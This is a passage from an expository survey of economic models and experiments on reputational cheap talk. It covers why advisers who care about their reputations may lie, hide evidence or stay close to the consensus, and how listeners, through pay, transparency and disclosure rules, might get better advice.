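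In the 1997 draft, Morris also considers bad advisers who know less than good ones. One of them is an "honest fool", who reports what she believes but has poor information. A good adviser then has a reason to lie only if her signal is very surprising. If she is right with probability γ and knows it, she is honest as long as the prior for the high state is between 1 − γ and γ. Morris's example is an investment adviser who hears good things about a crazy-sounding scheme. Because poorly informed people hear such things more often, she may keep quiet so that her client listens to her more conventional advice later.

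If a bad adviser is both biased and uninformed, Morris finds that a good adviser may have a reputational reason to always tell the truth. Suppose the bad adviser cares enough about the future to say "0" nearly as often as "1". Since she knows nothing, she is right only half the time, and a good adviser can distinguish herself by being right more often. The reputations are then close to those for the coin-tosser in the table.

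According to Morris, the results are the same if the bad adviser is honest and wants exactly what the listener wants, but is certain that the state is 1 whatever her signal. A good adviser may therefore hide her view to avoid sounding dogmatic as well as corrupt.

### What if the adviser is never wrong?

Morris's result also requires signals that are sometimes wrong. If signals are always right (γ = 1), there is an equilibrium in which both types tell the truth, provided they care enough about the second period. The listener treats any false message as proof that the adviser is bad, because good advisers never make mistakes.

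In the second period of the example, the decision maker would respond to "1" with an action of 2/3 if the adviser's reputation were still 1/2, and with 1/2 if he knew she was bad. If the first state is 0, a bad adviser who falsely says "1" would raise his first action from 0 to 1 but lower his second by 1/6. She therefore tells the truth if the second period matters at least six times as much to her as the first. A good adviser has nothing to gain from a false "0", which would also count as proof that she was bad.

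With γ = 0.99, both types always telling the truth is no longer an equilibrium, because a listener who expected the truth from both would attribute every wrong message to bad luck. The good adviser may still be honest in another equilibrium, but the listener again has reason to be suspicious of the message "1".

An adviser with a noisy signal may also report honestly if she can prove afterwards what the signal was. The listener then compares her message with the signal instead of with the state, so an honest mistake no longer looks like a lie. Morris therefore limits the theory to "soft" information, which the adviser cannot document, such as an expert's overall judgement.

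### What if the good adviser dislikes lying?

A false "0" costs Morris's good adviser something only because the listener believes it, so each lie costs less when more good advisers lie.

If an adviser also dislikes lying for its own sake, part of her reason not to lie stays the same however many others lie. She would rather report her signal even to a listener who ignored her. Morris expects this to make good advisers more likely to distinguish themselves from bad ones in equilibrium.

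*Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) adds an honest adviser, who always tells the truth, to Morris's good and bad advisers. All three types know the state exactly. Adding the honest type makes a new kind of lie possible, in which a good adviser takes the politically incorrect position by saying "1" when she knows the state is 0.

This cannot happen with only two periods. Good and honest advisers behave identically in the last period, so both the good and the bad adviser simply want the listener to think they are not bad. If a false "1" helped with that, the bad adviser would always say "1", since she also likes its effect on the listener's action. Saying "0" would then prove that an adviser was not bad, so a false "1" would not help.

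Chen and Ishida find a three-period equilibrium in which the good adviser always says "1" in the first period. Suppose 80 per cent of advisers are honest, 10 per cent good and 10 per cent bad, and the bad ones say "0" 95 per cent of the time when the state is 0. In that state, an adviser who says "0" is bad with probability 0.106, while one who falsely says "1" is bad with probability 0.048. The listener knows from the false "1" that she is not the honest type, so he ignores her in the second period, but her standing improves in the third. Bad advisers mostly say "0" because the listener then thinks they are probably honest and takes them seriously in the second period.

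The equilibrium exists if honest advisers are common enough and the third decision matters enough to the good adviser. The proof also assumes that the listener's possible payoff in state 1 has no upper limit, so the result is more an example of what can happen than a prediction. Still, it shows that a listener cannot always take a provocative opinion as a sign of blunt honesty. The lie can even benefit the listener by separating good advisers from bad ones before an important decision.

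### What if the adviser makes the decision?

Reputation works differently when the listener judges the adviser by a decision she makes herself. Suppose the listener in Morris's game lets the adviser choose the first action, which can be at most 1, and then asks for her advice on the second. A bad adviser would like to choose 1. If she did, her next recommendation would move his action only to 0.5, compared with 0.75 if he thought she was good. If the second period matters twice as much to her as the first, she would give up to 0.5 in the first action to be thought good. An adviser can therefore prove that she is good by choosing 0.5 or less.

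A good adviser with a high signal would like to choose 0.75. Choosing 0.5 instead lowers her payoff by 0.0625x1 now, while being thought bad would lower it by 0.031x2 later, so she chooses 0.5 if x2 is at least twice x1. Unlike the loss from a false "0" in cheap talk, this loss does not shrink when other good advisers do the same, so greater concern for reputation makes her more able to prove that she is good. The listener learns that she is good, but her first action is too low.

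Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who makes investment decisions over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates her own information. Eventually she becomes too conservative, unwilling to change her investments when new information arrives. As Morris explains in the 1997 draft, competent managers have more accurate information and would make more extreme decisions anyway, so every manager makes extreme decisions to look competent. Later, a manager who changed her investments would cast doubt on her earlier decisions.

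Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster, who doesn't know how able she is, does the opposite and moves her report towards what everyone expects. The manager's boldness suggests that she has strong evidence, much as a claim of near-certainty would for an adviser who knew her own ability. Morris gives two reasons why the manager also differs from the advisers in the draft: her decisions are related over time, and they are costly, so she can use an extreme one to set herself apart.

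### Judging motives and ability together

A listener often doubts both an adviser's motives and her ability. Pavesi and Scotti (2019), in *Good Lies*, find that doubting both can restore the honesty lost when he doubts only her motives.

In their model, a politician pays an adviser to tell him whether a reform would work. A biased adviser gains whenever he adopts a reform while she is working for him. An unbiased adviser cares only about her fees. After the first decision, the politician sees whether she was right and either keeps her or replaces her with a randomly chosen adviser. Her second fee depends on the probability that she is both able and unbiased. She does not know her own ability, which is unrelated to her bias.

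Suppose half of all advisers are able and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the rest guess. Suppose also that half of each group are biased. On average, an adviser's signal is right 70 per cent of the time. If everyone reports honestly, a correct report raises the probability that the adviser is able from 0.5 to 0.64, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.17. The politician therefore keeps her if she was right and replaces her if she was wrong. An unbiased adviser tells the truth because that gives her the best chance of being right. A biased adviser also tells the truth if the future matters at least 1.9 times as much to her as the present.

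Honest advice would break down if the politician knew that every adviser was able. If all advisers were honest, he would attribute a mistake to bad luck and have no reason to replace the adviser, so a biased adviser would always recommend reform. An unbiased adviser would then avoid recommending reform in order to look unbiased, and only babbling would remain. Pavesi and Scotti conclude that Morris's self-defeating reputation depends on ability not being in doubt. Their comparison is demanding because their unbiased adviser gives no weight to the current decision, which is the extreme case of the concern for reputation that leads to babbling in Morris's model.

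Honesty has a drawback for the politician, since he learns nothing about motives when biased and unbiased advisers behave alike. If the future matters only 1.63 times as much to advisers as the present, there is an equilibrium in which a biased adviser recommends reform after half of her low signals. These false recommendations are the "good lies" of the title. They make her wrong 40 per cent of the time instead of 30, so the politician replaces her more often. The probability that his next adviser is both able and unbiased is then 0.3125, compared with 0.30 if everyone is honest and 0.25 if he chose at random.

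With these numbers, the lies raise the value of the later advice to him from 0.30 to 0.3125 but, measured on the same scale, reduce the value of the first piece of advice from 0.5 to 0.375. He loses ten times as much in the first period as he gains in the second, so he would prefer the lies only if the second decision were more than ten times as important to him as the first. Lies by unbiased advisers are even less useful, because they lead him to dismiss people he would want to keep. Pavesi and Scotti find that lying can improve his choice of future advisers only if biased advisers lie more than unbiased ones.

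Doubt about ability does not keep advisers honest indefinitely either. In a version of the model with no final period, Pavesi and Scotti rule out any equilibrium in which both types always tell the truth and behaviour depends only on the adviser's current reputation. In such an equilibrium, a run of correct reports would raise her reputation for ability so high that the politician would keep her even after a mistake. A biased adviser could then recommend reform regardless of her signal, much as Benabou and Laroque's opportunist lies when investors trust her most.

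### What if she speaks more than once before the listener checks?

In the models so far, the listener learns the state after each piece of advice. In *Truth-telling Outcomes in a Reputational Cheap-talk Game with Binary Types* (Woo, 2022), the adviser can report two signals about the same state before the listener learns it. The listener is unsure only of her ability, and her second signal is at least as accurate as her first.

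If an adviser contradicts her first report, she is certain to be right once and wrong once, which looks worse than being right twice but better than being wrong twice. She may therefore be tempted to contradict herself even when her signals agree, to avoid the risk of being wrong twice. When her signals disagree, she may be tempted to repeat her first report so that she looks consistent.

In one of Woo's examples, 90 per cent of advisers are able. An able adviser's first signal is right 80 per cent of the time and her second 89 per cent, while a weak adviser's are right 50 and 67 per cent. If an adviser reports both signals honestly, the listener's estimate of the accuracy of her first signal becomes 0.785 if she is right twice, 0.748 if she is right once and 0.664 if she is wrong twice. Her payoff is the square of this estimate, so being right twice instead of once raises it by 0.057, and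 being wrong twice instead of once lowers it by 0.120.

When her signals agree, the odds are about 18 to 1 that they are right, so she willingly repeats herself. But if she had lied the first time and her second signal then supported the lie, her two signals would conflict, and the odds would be only 2 to 1 in favour of the second. Reporting the second signal honestly would mean repeating herself. Compared with contradicting herself, she would expect to gain 0.057 × 2/3 = 0.038 and lose 0.120 × 1/3 = 0.040, so she would lie again.

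Telling the truth in every possible situation is therefore not an equilibrium here. But an adviser who starts honestly never reaches the situation in which she would lie, and Woo shows that there is an equilibrium in which the listener hears the truth both times. This is consistent with Ottaviani and Sørensen's result that full honesty is generally impossible, because their result concerns signals that vary continuously, while Woo's adviser has only two possible signals. An adviser who knows her own ability is harder to keep honest, since a weak one has less confidence in her signals and more reason to use the safety net.

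## What can a listener do to get better advice?

In Morris's model, a good adviser may hide what she knows because the listener judges her by what she says. The listener might therefore do better not to judge her at all. Morris examines this by comparing his game with one in which the adviser's reputation stays at its starting level, as it would if a new listener with the same aims made the second decision knowing nothing about the first.

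Morris finds that judging the adviser has three effects. A bad adviser may lie less to protect her reputation (the *discipline effect*). The listener learns something about his adviser, which helps with the second decision (the *sorting effect*). But a good adviser may hide her evidence (the *political correctness effect*). The table shows their combined effect in the earlier worked example, where signals are right three times in four and half of advisers are good.

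| Situation | Average squared error, first decision | Average squared error, second decision |
|---|---|---|
| The listener can't judge the adviser | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| He judges her, good advisers are honest, and both decisions matter equally to bad ones | 0.229 | 0.225 |
| He judges her, good advisers are honest, and the second decision matters ten times as much to bad ones | 0.203 | 0.229 |
| He judges her, and good advisers care so much about the second decision that everyone babbles | 0.250 | 0.229 |

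If both decisions matter equally to bad advisers, they always say "1", so the listener gains only from sorting good advisers from bad. If the second decision matters ten times as much to them, they lie much less often, so his first decision improves, but he learns almost nothing about which kind of adviser he has. When everyone babbles, judging advisers neither improves his first decision nor helps him sort them, and he would gain 0.021x1 by committing not to judge. This gain is small. If the second decision matters 20 times as much to him as the first, his total loss falls by less than half a per cent.

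He could do better by judging the adviser less harshly instead of not judging her at all. Suppose that x2 is 20 times x1, and he promises to adjust his response to her second "1" by only 40 per cent as much as Bayes' rule recommends. If she says "0" in the first period, he will know that she is good, but he will respond to a later "1" with 0.65 instead of 0.75. If a good adviser with a high signal tells the truth in the first period, she gains 0.222x1 and loses 0.213x1 in the second period. She is therefore honest, and he still gets nearly two-thirds of the benefit of sorting.

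The listener will find this promise hard to keep, because once he knows that the adviser is good, he will want to choose 0.75. Morris notes that a listener who could commit to a decision rule, or to paying for accurate advice, would generally do so. His model is meant for settings where listeners do neither, such as public debate or a journal editor's dealings with referees.

### Letting the adviser commit

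An adviser may be able to commit more easily than the listener can. In *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, Orzach (2025) considers researchers who can withhold evidence but not fake it. A researcher will withhold evidence if she cares enough about her reputation and if a biased researcher with no reputation to protect would be more likely to disclose that evidence.

The second condition can hold because biased researchers look harder for evidence that suits them. Suppose half of researchers are biased and find such evidence 40 per cent of the time, while the others find it 20 per cent of the time. If all researchers disclosed what they found, disclosure would lower a researcher's reputation from 0.5 to 0.33, while silence would raise it to 0.57. An unbiased researcher who finds such evidence will stay silent if she cares enough about this difference.

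In one of Orzach's examples, the listener will reject a policy unless he sees proof that it is right, and biased researchers want him to adopt it regardless. Both biased and unbiased researchers may then conceal the proof, even though they and the listener would all want the policy adopted if he saw it. If unbiased researchers are more likely to find evidence, silence looks suspicious rather than disclosure, and a strong enough concern for reputation leads everyone to disclose.

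The remedy is a pre-analysis plan, in which a researcher states, before she sees the data, which results she will publish. The listener can then judge the plan instead of the result. If he takes any plan short of full disclosure as a sign of bias, both biased and unbiased researchers will promise to disclose everything, provided they care enough about their reputations. Someone else has to enforce the promise. A journal could do this by requiring every result in the plan and refusing any others.

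Plans can also do harm if researchers care little about their reputations. A biased researcher can then commit to disclosing selectively in the way that suits her best, and the listener may learn less than he would without plans. A plan cannot bind an adviser whose evidence is her own overall judgement, because nobody can check whether she has reported it.

### Paying for accuracy

Money might seem a simpler way to make an adviser honest. The forecaster in the earlier example expects growth of 4 per cent when the public expects 2. She wants to say "3", because the listener judges her by the signal he infers from her forecast, and "4" would imply a signal of 6. Suppose her payoff falls by one unit for each squared point of difference between the inferred signal and actual growth.

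The listener can offer the expert a bonus that shrinks by a set amount for each squared point of error in her forecast. If that amount is four units, she says "3.5". If it is 36 units, she says "3.9". No such bonus makes her completely honest, because she still gains from very small lies.

Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a fee that does restore honesty. Let V(m|s) again be her expected reputational payoff from reporting m, and let R(m) be the fee for that report. She will be honest only if a slight change in her report changes the fee by just enough to cancel its effect on her reputation:

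R′(m) = −V_m(m|m).

In the example, the right side is m − 2, so the fee is (m − 2)²/2. She earns nothing for repeating the public forecast of 2 per cent, but 2 units for forecasting 3 per cent and 8 units for forecasting 4 per cent. The fee rewards her for departing from the consensus, whether or not she is right, and so offsets her reputational reason to stay close to it.

The average fee is 4 units. Honest advice reduces the listener's average squared error to 2, from 2.73 when the expert can say only "above" or "below". The fee is therefore worth paying only if a squared point of error costs the listener more than about 5.5 times what a squared point of apparent error costs the expert. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the listener might pay less if the fee also depended on the outcome.

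The listener must also know how much the expert cares about her reputation. If she cared only half as much as he thought, this fee would lead her to exaggerate without limit.

### Paying for failure

Like Holmstrom's manager, an adviser who recommends projects can protect her reputation by recommending fewer of them. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) finds that the cheapest way for her employer to encourage her to recommend projects is to pay her when one she recommended fails.

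Suppose the employer wants the adviser to recommend every project with at least a 50 per cent chance of success, and she needs one more unit of expected pay to recommend one at exactly 50 per cent. Paying her a bonus of 2 units if the project succeeds would be enough, and so would paying her 2 units if it fails. But she will also recommend better projects, with chances of, say, up to 70 per cent. If the average chance is 60 per cent, the success bonus costs the employer 1.2 units per recommendation, mostly for projects she would have recommended anyway, while the failure payment costs only 0.8.

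The payment must not be so large that she would rather fail. A promise not to demote her after a failure gives her the same protection as cash. Lukyanov and colleagues also find that an employer should never remove all of her excess caution. A project at the ideal cutoff is worth nothing to him on average, so he loses very little by forgoing a few such projects, and he saves on payments.

If an employer reviews an adviser's recommendations and vetoes bad ones, he can protect her reputation by keeping the vetoes confidential, because outsiders then can't tell a veto from a decision to recommend nothing. A public veto damages her reputation as much as a failed project would. These results concern an employer who has agreed in advance to carry out any recommendation that passes review, so they don't apply directly to cheap talk.

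Clients can also make an adviser more cautious by working harder to carry out her advice. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) shows that when effort becomes easier for clients and they work harder, a failure reveals more about the adviser's ability. She may then stop giving advice altogether, which leaves clients worse off than before.

### Hiding the adviser's choice

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) asks when an employer should avoid seeing what an expert does. He distinguishes between seeing the expert's action, such as the shares a fund manager buys, and seeing its consequence, such as the fund's return.

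In his example, an expert must match her action to a state that is equally likely to be high or low. Half of experts are able. An able expert always gets a high signal when the state is high, but her signal is a coin toss when the state is low. A weak expert's signal is a coin toss in either state. An expert is therefore more likely to be able if her signal is high than if it is low.

Suppose the employer sees both the expert's action and its consequence, and expects her to follow her signal. Choosing "high" gives her a reputation of 2/3 if she is right and 1/2 if she is wrong. Choosing "low" gives her 1/2 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. "High" is at least as good for her reputation in either state, so she chooses it whatever her signal is, and she is right half the time.

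If the employer sees only whether she succeeded, her reputation will be 3/5 after a success and 2/5 after a failure. She then does best by following her signal, which is right five times in eight. The employer gets better decisions and learns more about her ability, despite seeing less.

The employer should promise not to look at the expert's action only if one choice would make the expert seem much more able than the other. If able experts recognised the low state at least three times in four, they would follow their signals even when watched, and he would learn more by watching. But he would learn most from seeing the action in the cases where he should promise not to look.

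A listener has to hear an adviser's advice to use it, but the voters or future employers who judge her don't have to hear it. Prat finds that fear of failure is what stops experts from conforming, so revealing an action is safer when people can also see its consequence. He suggests that this may explain why freedom-of-information laws often let governments withhold information about decisions still in progress. Sweden's law, for example, gave citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government had carried it out. Researchers can test the theory on committees that publish transcripts of their meetings.

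Seeing the consequences of advice can also make the advice worse. Fox and Van Weelden point out in *Costly transparency* that an expert may then favour whichever action is most likely to prove right, which isn't always the best one. An engineer who thinks a bridge is 90 per cent likely to be safe will probably be proved right if she says so, but she should still recommend closing it if a collapse would be bad enough.

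### Publishing conflicts of interest

Listeners often want to know about an adviser's conflicts of interest. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, study what a panel of experts should publish about these conflicts. Each expert leans towards one of two answers, perhaps because of who funds her, and is reluctant to report the other. She also wants to seem competent, though she doesn't know whether she is. The public sees every expert's report under her name and later learns which answer was right. The panel can keep the experts' leanings secret, publish them by name, or publish only how many experts lean each way.

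Naming the conflicted experts gives them an excuse to report what their funders would like. The public expects a named expert to do this whatever her ability, so it barely changes its opinion of her when she does. Lukyanov and Salakhov calculate how much reputation an expert can gain by reporting evidence against her leaning when hardly anyone else does so. In a large panel, she gains four times as much if the leanings are secret as she does if the conflicted experts are named, and five times as much if the panel publishes only the number of conflicted experts.

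When only a count is published, nobody can be sure that a particular expert has an excuse. An expert who reports against her own leaning also changes the public's guesses about who leans which way, but this adds to her incentive only if there are enough experts. In a panel of three, publishing the count gives an expert 58 per cent of the incentive she would have under secrecy. With ten or more experts, the count gives her a stronger incentive than secrecy does, and with 50 the incentive is 120 per cent of what it would be under secrecy.

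As long as the experts behave the same way, the listener learns as much about the question from the number who give each answer as from their names. If 12 of 20 experts lean towards "safe" but only nine report it, it matters to him that three fewer experts reported "safe" than leaned that way, but not which experts went against their leanings.

The scheme works only if outsiders can't already guess the experts' leanings and the panel publishes the count only after the reports are final. Even then, there is an equilibrium in which every expert simply follows her leaning.

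### Getting advisers to do their research

So far the adviser has received her information without having to work for it. If she does have to work for it, her concern for reputation also affects how much she learns. In *Analyst reputation, communication and information acquisition*, Meng (2012) uses a version of Morris's game in which a financial analyst can pay once, before the first period, for more accurate signals in both periods. Investors can't see whether she has paid.

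An analyst who shares investors' aims has more reason to pay for better information, because she wants them to make good decisions. A biased analyst always says "buy" in the last period, so better information is useful to her only for building her reputation before then. If information costs a moderate amount, only unbiased analysts buy it, and investors can treat accuracy as a sign of good motives.

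Suppose that half of analysts are unbiased and right 90 per cent of the time, and that the biased ones are right 60 per cent of the time. If everyone reports honestly, a correct "buy" raises an analyst's reputation from 0.5 to 0.6, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.2. In Morris's model, even a correct "buy" would lower her reputation. An unbiased analyst with good news expects a reputation of 0.56 if she says "buy" and 0.24 if she falsely says "sell". A biased analyst with bad news expects 0.44 if she truthfully says "sell" and 0.36 if she says "buy", so she will be honest if she cares enough about the future.

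Making research cheaper can leave investors worse off. If information is very cheap and the future matters enough to analysts, unbiased ones will buy it in any case. Biased ones would buy it too if first-period advice were informative, because accuracy would improve their reputations. But then both types would be equally accurate, and Morris's problem would return. Meng finds that in equilibrium only unbiased analysts buy the information, and first-period advice is empty.

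Meng describes a related 2011 model by Xu in which the biased adviser doesn't care about her reputation. Good advisers still avoid saying what she would say, but their concern for reputation also makes them gather better information, and this benefit outweighs the harm. However, *Analyst Reputation, Communication, and Information Acquisition* (Meng, 2015), the journal version of the analyst model, gives conditions under which more concern for reputation raises unbiased analysts' accuracy and investors' welfare over some ranges and lowers them over others.

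## Do real advisers behave as the models predict?

The models predict what an adviser will do with evidence that only she has, so they are hard to test on real advisers. A forecaster who says the economy will grow by 3 per cent may be honestly reporting a modest signal or toning down a strong one, and an outsider can't tell which. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, point out that researchers who only observe advisers cannot easily measure what the advisers know, let alone change it.

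Words can also drift from their literal meanings. If every analyst says "hold" when she means "sell", clients will learn to sell when they hear it, and a researcher who takes "hold" literally will count it as a lie even though it deceives nobody. Vague advice is hard to interpret too. Ottaviani and Sørensen predict that advisers who want to look able will give vague advice, but an analyst may say only "buy", "hold" or "sell" because clients find three ratings convenient, or because her evidence is too rough for a finer rating.

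Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems because the experimenter gives the advisers their signals and sets which messages they can send. But the advisers are usually students playing for small sums.

### Do enemies wait for the important decision?

Ettinger and Jehiel based a twenty-period game on Sobel's model. The game has only one equilibrium, so it gives exact predictions. They tested it on 417 people, mostly Paris undergraduates, between 2007 and 2019. In the standard sessions, eight people and two truth-telling machines advised ten listeners. Everyone played the game five times, with new random pairings each time.

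The fifth period counts five times as much as any other. In equilibrium, 14 per cent of the human advisers would tell the truth for four periods and then lie in the fifth, but twice as many did so. The table compares the predictions with what happened in each version of the game.

| Version | Predicted share of human advisers who first lie in the fifth period | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 28% |
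| One adviser in ten is a machine, not one in five | 7.5% | 25% |
| The fifth period counts ten times as much as the others | 18% | 19% |
| Listeners know what the human advisers want | 14% | 19% |
| The game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 5% |

The tactic in the third row became less common when the stakes rose, whereas the theory predicts that it will become more common, so the row supports the theory less than it appears to. The earnings also don't fit the theory. Over the first five periods of the standard sessions, advisers who used the tactic earned 361 points on average, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier. In equilibrium the two groups would earn the same, because otherwise those who lied earlier would switch to the tactic.

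It was profitable because listeners were too trusting in the fifth period. They understood that one lie exposed an adviser as an enemy, and they mostly ignored her afterwards. But while her record was clean, they followed her more closely each period, including the fifth. By then a clean record was more likely to belong to a person about to lie than to a machine, so they should have chosen an action near the middle. Instead their average action was only 0.29 away from her message.

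Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by a simple mistake. Listeners in the standard sessions knew that human advisers lied half the time overall. Suppose a listener wrongly assumes that this rate holds in every period. After four true reports, he puts the probability that the adviser is a machine at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 0.8, and so sees only a 10 per cent chance of a lie in the fifth period. An adviser who understands this will wait until then to lie. If a quarter of players reason fully and the rest make this kind of mistake, about 27 per cent of human advisers should use the tactic.

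They chose the figure of a quarter to fit the standard sessions, so the other versions test their explanation better. It correctly predicts that having fewer machines will make little difference, but it does no better than the standard theory when the game ends after the fifth period. In that version, advisers seem to have lied more or less at random. Unlike the short game, the longer one also gave each human adviser a quota of nine to eleven lies, which may have affected how people planned.

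Experience made listeners more careful. In the last two rounds of the standard sessions, 30 per cent of listeners whom an adviser had already deceived in this way became more cautious in the fifth period, compared with 3 per cent of the others. When listeners knew the advisers' aims, the tactic no longer benefited advisers after two rounds. The equilibrium may therefore describe experienced listeners better than new ones, although real advisers can often find new listeners.

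These results support Sobel's mechanism, since many hostile advisers told the truth until they had the most to gain by lying. They don't support his equilibrium, in which listeners expect the betrayal and discount the advice. They also don't show whether friendly advisers are honest, because machines played that role.

Tergiman and Villeval's *The Way People Lie in Markets* reports an experiment in which experts with a reputation to protect switched to lies they could deny. This result supports Benabou and Laroque's account of how opportunists avoid exposure. Their model also predicts that investors find such experts out in the long run, but that is harder to test in a session lasting a couple of hours.

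### Do people hide unpopular views?

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, asked students at two Californian universities how far they agreed with statements on subjects such as Confederate statues, reparations for slavery and preferred pronouns. He randomly assigned them to a private group, who knew their answers were anonymous, or a public group, who learned that about 200 other students would see their individual answers. In the last of the three waves, the screen also showed students in the public group their own names.

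The public answers were closer than the private ones to the views students considered acceptable on campus. Across 1,699 students, the difference was about 0.13 standard deviations, and no single statement accounts for it. On eleven-point scales, the shifts ranged from 0.11 to 0.33 points. Answers to uncontroversial questions, such as whether to abolish the penny, hardly changed. In the 2021 draft, which covered only the first wave, Braghieri found a larger difference of 0.24 standard deviations.

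A shift like this doesn't have to destroy information. Suppose half of students privately give a policy 4 out of 10 and the rest give it 6. If they all add one point in public, a listener can subtract it and lose nothing. If instead half of each group add two points and the others are honest, the average shift is still one point, but a public "6" is equally likely to come from an honest supporter or an exaggerating sceptic. Braghieri calls this *scrambling*. It happens when people differ in how much they care about their image, and unlike pooling, it doesn't require everyone to give the same approved answer.

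Nobody can observe students' true opinions, so Braghieri tested how well their answers predicted other facts about them, including whether they identified as Democrats and whether they had chosen to share a possible $100 prize with a charity that supports transgender athletes. They made that choice before they knew which group they were in. If public answers contain less information about students' opinions, they should also be worse at predicting facts correlated with those opinions.

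Students' public answers were less informative than their private ones. Given one student who is a Democrat and one who isn't, a guess at which is which would be right 82 per cent of the time using private answers and 75 per cent using public ones. For the donation, the figures were 83 and 73 per cent. Answers to the uncontroversial questions predicted party about equally badly in both groups. By a broader measure of how much the answers reveal, public statements were 30 to 50 per cent less informative, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Bocconi University.

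The loss of information is therefore much larger than one would expect from the small average shift, partly because Independents and Republicans changed their answers under pressure more than Democrats did, which made the two groups sound more alike. In the first wave, the gap between liberal students and the rest was one and a half times as wide in private as in public.

To see whether students correct for this pressure, as Morris's listener does, Braghieri showed the public answers to another group and asked them to estimate the private ones. They tended to take the public answers at face value unless he drew their attention to the pressure. When they did allow for it, they overestimated its effect, except in an earlier version that gave them two examples of the effect's actual size. They also misjudged who was changing their answers. In the first wave, many expected white and male students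 to change their answers most, but the important difference was in political views.

The evidence is consistent with Morris's claim that concern for reputation makes public statements less informative, but it doesn't test his explanation. The students had no later advice to give, so they were probably protecting their standing with one another, as Loury's speakers do, rather than their future influence. To test Morris's explanation, an experiment would have to vary the importance of later decisions while keeping the social pressure the same.

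### Do advisers hide surprising evidence?

Meloso and colleagues tested the model in which an adviser wants only to look well informed. To create a signal that might or might not be informative, they used balls with a coloured core hidden inside a coloured shell. The state was the colour of the core, blue or orange, and the adviser saw only the shell. Half the time the ball came from an informative urn, in which the shell always matched the core. The rest of the time it came from an urn in which half the shells were blue and half orange, whatever the colour of the core. The listener heard the adviser's report, saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The adviser's pay rose with this estimate, while the listener's pay depended on how accurate it was.

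Blue cores made up 60 per cent of the total in one treatment and 80 per cent in the other. An adviser could not misreport a blue shell, but she could report an orange one as blue. In the first treatment, an orange shell means that the core is orange with probability 67 per cent, so honesty is an equilibrium. In the second, the probability is 43 per cent, and in the only equilibrium she always says "blue". The threshold between the two cases is a prior of 0.75, as in the earlier example with two signals.

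Ninety-four people took part, each playing 64 rounds with changing partners. Before seeing the shell, advisers chose whether to report it truthfully. Once they had experience, they chose to be truthful 49 per cent of the time in the first treatment and 37 per cent in the second. The difference is in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but it is much smaller than a switch from complete honesty to none.

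Advisers differed from one another. About 41 per cent hid orange shells most of the time in both treatments, and 30 per cent were mostly truthful in both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15 per cent were mostly truthful in the first treatment and mostly untruthful in the second, so few people changed their behaviour as sharply as the most informative equilibrium requires. The first treatment also has an equilibrium in which advisers always say "blue", so the 41 per cent were not necessarily making a mistake.

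In an earlier version of the paper, Meloso and colleagues singled out two results that standard theory did not predict. Many reports were truthful even when honesty was not in the adviser's interest, and listeners reacted too strongly to whether a report was correct. The next table shows the second result for "blue" reports, the only ones that could be lies. The best estimates are those a listener would make if they knew how often advisers actually lied.

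| Blue cores | Report of "blue" | Listeners' average estimate that the urn was informative | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Correct | 54% | 57% |
| 60% | Wrong | 35% | 40% |
| 80% | Correct | 56% | 55% |
| 80% | Wrong | 30% | 44% |

When 80 per cent of cores are blue, many advisers say "blue" whatever they see. A wrong "blue" then mostly shows that the adviser was playing safe, so it should hardly affect her reputation. But listeners punished it more heavily than in the other treatment, as if they thought advisers had become more honest. Meloso and colleagues can reproduce this pattern by assuming that listeners mistake accuracy for honesty. When most cores are blue, an adviser who says "blue" is usually right, so she seems honest.

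The mistake makes advice a little better by weakening the temptation to hide an orange shell. If listeners had judged "blue" reports correctly in the second treatment, an adviser with an orange shell would have gained about 15 percentage points of reputation by hiding it. She actually gained about 10, so hiding it was still clearly worthwhile.

Further sessions replaced the listeners with computers. When the computer always treated the advice as truthful and 60 per cent of cores were blue, the share of truthful plans rose by 17 percentage points, to about two-thirds. When 80 per cent were blue, the share did not change. A computer that started with no assumption about advisers' honesty and learned from experience had no effect in either case. Advisers therefore respond to the incentives in the model. At 60 per cent, they lacked confidence that human listeners would believe them, which an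 honest equilibrium requires.

In experiments where the adviser has a known bias, advisers usually reveal more than theory predicts. In this experiment, they revealed more than predicted when honesty was impossible in equilibrium, but less than they could have when honesty was possible. The evidence supports Ottaviani and Sørensen's prediction about the direction in which the prior changes advice, and the sessions with computers support the mechanism behind it. The experiment does not test their finer results, such as the limit of two messages, because its advisers had only two possible signals.

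### Do professional forecasters stay close to the consensus?

Researchers have more data on stock analysts than on almost any other kind of adviser, because analysts publish forecasts of company earnings and the companies later announce the real figures. In the models of reputation, analysts may publish numbers that differ from what they really expect, even when their livelihoods depend on accuracy. Keane and Runkle, whom Meloso and colleagues quote, argued in 1998 that this dependence means the published numbers must be what analysts really expect.

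Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, compared junior analysts with senior ones. Juniors were more likely than seniors to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true after bold forecasts, those far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Juniors also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often. Scharfstein and Stein's model of herding would predict this if juniors have more to prove.

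Staying close to the consensus is weaker evidence of herding than it seems, because junior analysts may simply know less. The forecaster in the earlier example has a signal of 6 per cent when the public expects growth of 2. If her signal is as precise as the public information, her honest forecast is 4. If its error has a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 2, she should give it a weight of only one-fifth, and her honest forecast is 2.8. The finding about dismissals is more persuasive, because it shows that junior analysts' employers gave them a reason to be cautious however much they knew.

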